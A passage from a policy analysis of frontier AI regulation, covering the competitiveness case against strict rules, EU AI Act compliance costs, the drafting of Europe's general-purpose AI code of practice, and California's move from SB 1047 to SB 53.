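Draghi was writing about a whole economy. Applying the competitiveness argument to frontier AI rules takes four premises, which opponents of SB 1047 had also relied on:

1. Strict rules add a material cost.
2. The cost moves development, investment or product launches elsewhere.
3. Rivals will not match the rules.
4. The loss outweighs the safety gained.

The argument needs all four. A trivial cost will not make a company move, and a company gains little by moving to a place with similar rules. Even if some companies leave, a government can reasonably keep a rule that prevents enough harm.

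### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of the AI Act's cost concern high-risk AI systems, and they vary widely. The Commission originally put the maximum cost to a company at €10,000. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that Commission staff have since acknowledged that several of their estimates may have been too low. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 in startup costs for a high-risk system and another $100,000 a year. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and that it could add up to 17% to development costs.

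The early estimates differed partly over whether to count the cost of a quality management system, a company's documented procedures for controlling how it builds and checks its products. Setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes how Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included this cost in his figure, while Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had such a system. Each may be right about different companies, since an established maker of medical devices probably has one, but a start-up that screens job applications may not.

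A cost of €400,000 might strain a start-up, but it is small for a frontier developer. In December 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that favored stricter rules for large models, estimated that a developer had to invest about €457 million to build a model like OpenAI's GPT-4. The €400,000 is less than 0.1% of that.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) also estimated the cost of the rules for general models directly. It used the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on tests. It lengthened the tests by a third for each tenfold increase in computing, and added the costs of outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system. The costs in this table are in thousands of euros.

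| Training operations | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality system | Total | Share of the developer's investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 363 | 101 | 360 | 824 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | 483 | 138 | 360 | 981 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | 644 | 410 | 360 | 1,414 | 0.07% |

A hundredfold increase in computing less than doubles the cost of compliance, while the investment grows from about €61 million to almost €2 billion. The percentages look especially small because The Future Society counted the purchase of all the chips as part of the investment. The Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Compliance would be about 2% of a €50 million training bill. That is still low, but these are rough calculations for a draft that never became law, and they come from an organization that was arguing for stricter rules.

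The calculation also leaves out delay, which could cost far more than staff and paperwork. A developer that expects to earn €1 billion a year from a new model loses about €19 million in revenue for each week that testing delays the launch. That is more than thirteen times the compliance bill for the largest model in the table. The developer may recover some of this later, but perhaps not if customers have chosen a rival's model. An estimate of the cost of frontier rules therefore needs to account for how long the required tests take and whether the developer would have run them anyway.

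Leading developers already do some of this work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of Europe's code for frontier models with the published policies of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a company already runs a test, a law that requires the test only adds the obligation to document it and keep running it. But a company that hasn't followed its published policy would also have to pay for the test.

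Frontier duties also seem to be a minor part of the AI Act's burden, judging by the Commission's own figures. When it proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, the Commission estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of the saving would come from dropping companies' duty to train their staff in AI, and nearly all the rest from postponing the high-risk rules. Even if companies invested all of the saving in AI, it would close less than 1% of the $60 billion gap in venture capital that Draghi reported.

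Compliance is most burdensome for small firms because a quality management system costs much the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million. Draghi concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with European digital law. This is a good reason to exempt small firms, as frontier laws largely do through their thresholds. In late 2023 The Future Society counted six companies with models above 10^24 operations, five of them American and one Chinese. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

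ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) drew the opposite conclusion from Draghi's findings, arguing that a rule too onerous for small businesses should be scrapped for large ones too. That would make sense if the rule did equal good in both cases, but a frontier developer's models are the most likely to cause the catastrophic harms these laws target. Testing also takes a far smaller share of its budget than of a small business's.

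The division between the two groups may change. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations will cover companies with smaller budgets, and the percentages in the table will understate the burden on those companies.

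*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing AI models, and found few explicit references to the Act. Developers who did mention it mostly wrote about who was responsible for complying rather than how they had complied. Developers who share models publicly do not seem overwhelmed by paperwork, but they may also be ignoring the law or unaware of it, and the search would miss those who gave up because of it.

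### Whether companies, money and products move

The best evidence that European digital rules deter business comes from the GDPR. A 2024 study by Demirer and colleagues, which Draghi cited, found that the law led EU companies to reduce the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15%, relative to similar American companies. It raised the cost of data by 24% in software and by 18% in manufacturing and services. Storing less data can also be a benefit, since one purpose of a privacy law is to stop companies from keeping personal data they do not need.

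The newsletter Silicon Continent has collected further studies. After the GDPR, the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and the number of new apps entering Google's app store halved. Large firms with their own data gained market share. Comparing the EU with the United States is sensible because it removes changes that affected both, such as a worldwide fall in investment. But if investors moved deals from the EU to the United States, the 26.1% figure includes the American gain and so overstates the EU's own loss. The app figure does not show how many of the missing apps people would have used.

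These results show that digital rules can deter investment, but they are a poor guide to the effects of frontier AI rules, because the GDPR covers almost every company that handles personal data and makes few exceptions for small ones. A start-up that cannot afford a privacy lawyer might fail to raise money, but it would use far too little compute to reach a threshold of 10^25 operations.

The GDPR affects frontier developers in another way, because they train their models on huge amounts of text from the public web, some of which is personal data. In his 2025 speech, Draghi said that legal uncertainty over this data caused costly delays and slowed the release of AI in Europe. If he is right, the remedy is a clearer privacy law, because removing safety tests from the AI Act would not reduce that uncertainty.

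There is less evidence about launches, and Draghi gave no count of delayed products. The best-known case is Meta's decision in 2024 to withhold an advanced model from Europe, which Lofgren cited in arguing against SB 1047. This was a real loss for European customers, but withholding the model did not move any research out of Europe. Meta was also not yet subject to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which took effect only in August 2025, although it may have been anticipating them.

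Threats to leave are even weaker evidence. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules were too strict. OpenAI stayed, and by September 2025, according to Draghi, most major developers had signed codes of practice under the Act. A company has good reason to exaggerate its willingness to leave while lawmakers are still writing the rules, and lawmakers usually cannot tell whether it is bluffing.

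The location of developers supports the competitiveness argument less than it first seems to. Draghi reported in 2025 that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, China 15 and the EU three, but the AI Act's duties on such models had not begun in 2024. Fear of the coming law may have deterred some developers, but most of the gap predated it. Draghi himself dated Europe's decline relative to America to the mid-1990s, when Europe failed to benefit from the early internet. That was two decades before the GDPR.

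Start-ups have also been leaving Europe for many years. Of the 147 companies founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi attributed these moves mainly to the size of the American market and the money available there. A start-up that expands from Texas to Ohio stays under one set of federal rules and can raise large sums at home, while a European start-up that expands across a border has to deal with another country's regulators.

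In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford similarly attributes Europe's lag to weak capital markets, a fragmented market and a shortage of talent rather than to strict digital rules. Draghi's diagnosis is close to hers. He named financing, skills and access to a large single market as three weaknesses that the EU must urgently address in AI, cloud and quantum computing. The EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital funds, while the United States raised 52%. The EU had 203 information technology graduates per million inhabitants, compared with 335 in the United States, and many of its best people left for better jobs abroad.

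Under Bradford's explanation, regulation is still partly to blame, because it causes some of the fragmentation. The GDPR allows member states to set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. The difficulty here is that rules differ from country to country, and a growing company would find one strict rule for the whole Union easier to follow than 27 mild ones that conflict. Frontier rules largely avoid this problem because they are set in one EU regulation.

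Electricity also affects where companies build data centers. Draghi said in 2025 that European industrial power prices were on average more than double American ones, and that power already accounted for up to 40% of a data center's operating costs. With a difference that large, €1.4 million of testing is unlikely to determine where a developer trains a model. The stronger claim is that rules discourage European companies from ever reaching the frontier. That would require investors to avoid companies years before the frontier duties applied to them, and studies of the GDPR cannot show whether they do.

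### Whether rivals match the rules

Europe's main rivals have moved toward lighter rules, at least nationally. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made American dominance in AI a goal of federal policy. The following month, Vice President J.D. Vance warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, not to models that companies use internally. Abiri reports that the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang believes this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones. The Chinese government still keeps its controls on political content and security, however.

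The premise is much weaker within the United States, because California and New York have their own frontier laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that these laws and Europe's code take a similar approach, which often includes incident reporting, but differ in which models and companies they cover. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still face a frontier law, and the AI Act would still apply to it for as long as it sold its model in Europe.

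Lenient rules elsewhere help only a developer that is willing to give up the strict market, as Wiener had argued about California. A Chinese company that sells nothing in Europe can ignore the AI Act and may develop its models faster as a result, but any company that competes for European customers has to follow the Act, as its European rivals do.

### Whether the loss outweighs the safety gained

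This premise is the hardest to test because it requires weighing costs in euros against disasters that do not happen. Draghi acknowledged that the benefits of regulation are harder to quantify and that assessments of its net cost hardly consider them. As an example, he cited a Commission review that found European chemicals laws cost €9.5 billion a year but also brought large benefits for health and the environment.

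One can calculate how much risk a rule must remove to pay for itself. Suppose the tests it requires cost €1.4 million, The Future Society's figure for the largest models. Suppose also that the harm they might prevent would cost €500 million, close to SB 1047's minimum for a damaging cyberattack. The tests break even if they lower the chance of that harm by about 0.3 percentage points. If they also delay by one week a model that earns €1 billion a year, and the developer never recovers the revenue, they must lower the chance by about 4 percentage points.

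A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would justify much more spending for the same reduction in risk. But money spent on tests that do not work is wasted, and in 2024 both Lofgren and Anthropic doubted that anyone had reliable methods yet. The case against a frontier duty is therefore strongest where the duty causes long delays and nobody knows whether it helps.

Another version of the argument concerns national security. It holds that a country should put off oversight until it has won the AI race, because every month gained is worth more than any reduction in risk. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and winning the race adds more to security than the rushed technology takes away.

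Abiri's best evidence is that the American lead over China in AI has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

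He attributes the convergence to cheaper computing, published models and researchers who change jobs. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model that matched one of OpenAI's, while American competitors had spent roughly $100 million on a comparable model. DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher than $6 million.

These figures may exaggerate how far China had caught up. When two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores can hardly differ, even if one is much better at harder work. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Even so, given these figures, anyone who promises that a year of lighter rules will secure a lasting lead bears the burden of proof.

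Abiri relies largely on evidence from environmental regulation to judge whether rules slow developers. He cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. Vogel and Kagan had earlier found much the same. His claims about security are less certain. He expects looser rules to help spread propaganda first, then biological weapons, and finally systems that people cannot control. He overstates the risk when he writes that racing "guarantees" this last outcome, since a company may take precautions that no law requires.

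Abiri's argument also fits Europe less well than America. Draghi wanted Europe to catch up and did not promise it a lasting lead. If AI spreads as quickly as Abiri believes, a country would only briefly gain from loosening its rules or fall behind from keeping them strict. European companies could then use the best foreign models soon after their release and get much of the productivity Draghi hoped for. They would still depend on foreign suppliers, which was one of his main worries.

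### A race to loosen, with invented numbers

The title *Mutually Assured Deregulation* refers to each country loosening its rules to get ahead, which leaves all of them less safe. A small example shows how sensible decisions can lead to this outcome.

Suppose jurisdictions A and B both have strict frontier AI laws, and each gets benefits worth 10 a year. If only one loosens its law, it takes business worth 4 from the other. Each loosening also creates a risk that reduces each jurisdiction's benefits by 3, because a cyberattack or an engineered disease can cross borders. If both loosen, neither gains business from the other, and each bears both risks.

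| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **A loosens** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B stays strict, A can raise its benefits from 10 to 11 by loosening. If B loosens, A can raise them from 3 to 4 by loosening too. B faces the same choices, so both loosen and each ends up with 4 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs because a government that loosens its law considers the business it gains and its own share of the risk, but not the harm to its neighbor.

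The result depends on the numbers. If loosening alone gained only 2 in business, A would get 9 by loosening while B stayed strict, and 4 instead of 5 by loosening after B had done so. A would therefore keep its strict law whatever B did. Rules that apply based on where customers are make this case more likely, because a rival jurisdiction has less business to gain. The evidence that frontier rules drive companies away is weak, which also makes this case more likely. But a legislature that wrongly expects to lose 4 will loosen its law anyway.

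The example also assumes that any business one side gains comes from the other, whereas Draghi thought lighter rules would let Europe produce more overall. Suppose that loosening also raised each side's own output by 7, whatever the other did. Both would then get 11 after loosening, compared with 10 under strict laws. Both are better off only if the extra output is worth more than 6, the cost to each side of the two risks.

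A lasting lead changes the result for one side only. Suppose A starts ahead and can use a period of loose rules to secure a lead worth 8, which B cannot undo by loosening later. A then gets 12 when both loosen, more than the 10 it gets when both are strict, so it has no reason to agree to mutual restraint. B gets 4 at best. For A to prefer this outcome, the lead must again be worth more than 6 to it. A lead of a few months is unlikely to be worth that much in ordinary commerce, but Abiri concedes that even a year might be enough if it brought decisive advantages, such as a breakthrough in defense. The lead would be worth less if A could not control the model it had rushed to build.

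Governments also make these choices repeatedly, so A could promise to stay strict as long as B does and to loosen permanently if B loosens. B would then gain 1 in the year it loosened and lose 6 in every later year. Loosening would benefit B only if it valued next year's benefits at less than one-seventh of this year's, as a government close to an election might. The agreement also requires each side to notice when the other has loosened its rules. It is easy to see a legislature raise a threshold or repeal a duty, but much harder to see a regulator quietly stop checking whether developers follow a law still in force.

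## Europe's code of practice for frontier models (2024 to 2025)

The AI Act states the duties of frontier developers in a few broad sentences. Draghi's report did not ask the EU to drop these duties, but when it was published, nobody had settled what they meant in practice. Between September 2024 and July 2025, independent experts wrote a code of practice with instructions for meeting them, and much of the rules' strictness depended on that code.

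### The duties in the Act

The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. The lower level starts at about 10^23 training operations, according to the think tank CSIS. Developers at this level must document their models, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

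Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have four more duties under Article 55. They must:

1. evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks;
3. record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack.

A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this category. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it. SB 1047, which Newsom faulted for overlooking small models, gave regulators no such power.

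The lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above California's threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

### Why a voluntary code

Article 55 does not specify who should test a model, which risks count or how many days amount to undue delay. Lawmakers left these details open because the technology was new. The AI Act is a product safety law, and CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that such laws rely heavily on technical standards from European standards bodies. The code was meant as a stopgap until those bodies wrote standards for general-purpose models. Broad wording also let national governments, which had been reluctant to impose any duties on frontier developers, agree on a law without settling how demanding it would be.

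Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still meet Article 55 and show in some other way that it has done so. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### From first draft to final text

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, who had just campaigned for SB 1047, led the group on technical safeguards. The chairs held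 separate workshops for developers, which gave the companies an extra chance to make their case. They also met members of the European Parliament and national officials.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

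### Who tests the model

External evaluation was among the most disputed parts of the code. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by the AI Office or other outsiders. The chairs had not yet decided when such testing would be unnecessary or who would qualify to do it. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the Act did not provide for external audits.

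Industry also objected that the requirement went beyond the law. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies were right that the text of the Act makes external evaluation optional. But the Act does require state-of-the-art evaluation, and one can reasonably argue that a developer's tests of its own product fall short of that.

Other participants doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators. The 76 experts surveyed about 27 safety measures in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) were more confident. Between 62% and 87% of them, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and at least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. However, there may still be too few people to carry out a technically feasible measure for every developer.

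The chairs kept the requirement in the third draft but delayed it until November 2025 to give developers time to find assessors. They also let developers reject assessors who would not protect trade secrets, explained that the AI Office did not have to be involved, and exempted models derived from one already judged safe. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicate work on derived models.

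The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have passed the code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know it well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

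- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No other known difference between the models would materially raise the risk.

The developer applies this test to each risk separately. Suppose its current model has passed the full assessment, and the developer plans a cheaper version and a new flagship. The cheaper version is weaker in every relevant way, so it needs no external evaluators. The flagship is no better than the current model at biology or chemistry but much better at hacking, so it needs external evaluators for cyberattacks, though perhaps not for biological and chemical weapons. If the developer later finds that the reference model was unsafe, it has six months to find another reference model or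 do the work it skipped.

This exception should rarely help a developer that is advancing the frontier, because a more capable model will usually score higher. But a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. The text also does not clearly stop a developer from making a series of small improvements, each using the previous model as its reference, so that the total increase is large but no step requires external evaluation.

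The second exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk, adequate information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. Under the exception, the developer can release the model without the evaluation, but it must account for the resulting uncertainty when it judges the risk and explain to the AI Office how it met the exception's conditions. A developer that dislikes external scrutiny could search halfheartedly, so the AI Office needs to read these explanations critically.

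External evaluation need not cause a long delay. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If a developer finished its model, spent four weeks looking for evaluators and then waited four weeks for results, it would lose about €154 million in revenue on a model expected to earn €1 billion a year. But the extra delay could be close to zero if the developer looked for evaluators during training and they worked alongside its own testers.

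### Which risks count

The list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six to four. The first draft listed cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into loss of control, and the third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list. The final list is cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

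Merging automated research into loss of control changed little, because developers must still consider models that create or improve other models. Removing discrimination from the list mattered more, because developers must set measurable risk levels for each of the four listed risks, while discrimination is now only an example to consider when they look for other risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk may help explain the removal, since it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate in hiring or lending.

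In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in official guidelines, because the term had to mean the same thing whether or not a developer signed the code.

### How quickly developers must report incidents

On incident reporting, the first draft repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay" and set no deadlines. Participants broadly supported reporting but wanted clearer timing, according to the chairs' notes in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs adapted the Act's deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which vary with the kind of harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

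| Incident | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Grave physical injury | 10 days | 15 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

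The final text gives developers longer to report grave injuries, but it extends the two-day and five-day deadlines to cases where the developer only has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. Developers must also keep incident records for longer. The second draft required 12 months, and after several participants called that too short, the chairs raised it to 36 months in the third draft. The final text requires five years.

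### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Many of the others are small, and the safety chapter applies only to the few developers of models with systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, are not on the list, but they still have to meet the Act's duties for any model with systemic risk that they place on the European market.

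xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It said that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Its choice is evidence against the claim that the safety chapter was the hardest part for a frontier developer to accept.

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still applied to Meta, but by not signing, the company kept the freedom to argue for a narrower reading of its duties.

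### Whether the final code is weaker than its drafts

The final code is weaker than the later drafts in several respects, but not all. The chairs explained many of the changes they made in the third draft but not those in the final text, so it is harder to tell who secured the last concessions.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work of external evaluators | Risk assessments, including model tests | Model tests | Weaker |
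| Start of external evaluation | November 2025 | No grace period | Stricter |
| Exemption for similar models | No higher scores or added capabilities | Minor increases allowed | Weaker |
| Security | At least a fixed level set by the research organization RAND | Developer sets its own goal, subject to minimum requirements | Weaker |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | Separate promise not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is an example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker |
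| Full risk report to the AI Office | By release | Up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office accepts the developer's good faith | Weaker |
| Updates on the most capable models | After material changes | Also every six months, with exceptions | Stricter |

The code's requirements to publish safety information became weaker during drafting. The second draft required signatories to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and model reports. The third draft required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk, a change the chairs made to match the Act more closely. The final text keeps that condition and requires only summaries. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so these changes weakened public scrutiny much more than official oversight.

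Developers also won some concessions that did not last. Many participants, particularly developers, complained that the second draft would create too much paperwork, so the chairs removed a separate review of whether a company had followed its own framework. Samwald and colleagues restored it in the final text as part of a review, required at least once a year, that must cover any past breaches and the reasons for them.

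Of the five measures of stringency, the code could substantially change only duties and checking, because the Act had already fixed coverage, penalties and the starting date. Some duties became lighter, but the most important ones survived. A signatory must still assess the four risks, bring in external evaluators for most major advances, and hold back a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. But the developer sets the standard for acceptable risk, and the AI Office does not approve models before release.

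Competitiveness probably played some part in these changes, since developers complained about the workload. But the chairs mostly recorded concerns about paperwork, unclear terms, trade secrets and a shortage of evaluators, not about companies leaving Europe. The chairs could accept many of these points without believing that Europe had to loosen its rules to keep up with America.

### Compared with American law

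No American state had a frontier safety law in force when the chairs finished the code in July 2025. New York's legislature had passed one, but the governor had not signed it. Europe's rules for frontier developers were therefore stricter than any American law, although the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026.

The code is also more demanding than SB 53, the law California enacted that September. SB 53 lets developers decide whether to use external evaluation and only requires them to disclose whether they did. CSIS found that the European rules also cover more kinds of harm than the state laws, including large-scale manipulation. Under the European rules, a single death can count as a serious incident, while the state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state laws require faster reporting in an emergency, within 24 hours when there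 is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

SB 1047 would have been stricter than the European code in some respects, such as its yearly audits and its checks on cloud customers. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time. California's legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it, which left Europe with the stricter rules.

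## From the veto to SB 53 (2025)

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California write rules for frontier models. A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to do what they say, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

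### The governor's experts

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Li had opposed SB 1047. The reviewers of the group's first draft included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, and Stoica, who had warned against it.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would draw on what developers know about their models but let others check it.

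Newsom's strongest objection to SB 1047 had been the lack of evidence about risks and remedies. The group replied that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. The harm from a nuclear weapon, for example, can be predicted without seeing one explode. The evidence had also grown since the veto. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and developers warned in their own reports that their next models might help novices make biological weapons. The group wanted rules that would produce the evidence still missing, such as duties to disclose safety practices and report accidents.

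A developer can disclose only what it knows, so the group called third-party risk assessment "essential". Thousands of outside researchers could find problems that a company's staff had missed, and they would have no commercial ties to the company. By that standard, an auditor whom the developer pays is only partly independent. The group's most concrete proposal was a legal safe harbor for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid testing models for safety flaws. The group listed third-party auditing as one of the lessons from other industries but did not specifically recommend a mandatory annual audit.

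On coverage, Bommasani and colleagues advised against relying on compute thresholds alone and against general thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also wanted officials to be able to update thresholds, and even the quantities measured, as the technology changed.

The group wrote almost nothing about legal liability. It mentioned that disclosure might reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits and conceded that transparency alone does not compensate anyone for harm. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, pointed out this gap. The duty of reasonable care had been one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and Wiener could not cite the governor's own experts to support bringing it back.

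The group also rejected the idea that safety rules must harm competitiveness. It argued that high standards had helped American technology sell abroad and that a serious failure could damage the reputation of American AI. Its example was the seat belt, which the federal government required in new cars in 1968 without making American carmakers less competitive. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a seat-belt rule applies to every car sold in the country, foreign or American. The group acknowledged that governments can confine car rules within their borders more easily than rules about computing.

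### From a narrow bill to audits (January to July)

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on 7 January, five months before the experts finished, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At first the bill kept only two uncontroversial parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed it in May by 37 votes to 0.

Wiener added the safety rules on 8 July. In a press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he linked them to the group's report and to a recent 99–1 US Senate vote against blocking state AI regulation. The expanded bill covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a safety protocol, risk assessments with each new model, and assessments of their internal use of models. They would also have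 to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

Even before the late cuts, the bill was much less strict than SB 1047. It had no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

On 16 July, the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter despite renewed objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law reported in *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The amendments appear in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for that day's hearing. The most important amendment required a yearly independent audit from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had followed its own protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to judge compliance. The developer would have had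 to give the auditor access to its records, and the auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general.

The late start was a response to a common complaint, which the experts had also heard, that there were too few qualified auditors. The committee reasoned that a firm date would encourage people to enter the auditing business. It compared developers without auditors to students grading their own exams.

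The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and it set fines that rose with the seriousness of the breach. One amendment narrowed the bill by exempting developers with $100 million or less in annual revenue. Anthropic had suggested that figure in its own proposal nine days earlier.

### The September cuts

The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which of hundreds of bills go forward. The bill still included audits on 20 August, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), but two rounds of amendments had removed them by 5 September. The Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee for another hearing because it had been "substantially amended", as that committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and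 Consumer Protection* (2025).

| Provision | After the July amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Developers above the compute threshold with less revenue | No duties | Basic duties |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
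| Maximum fine | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the breach | $1 million for any breach |
| Theft of a model | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public, with redactions | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of safety incidents |

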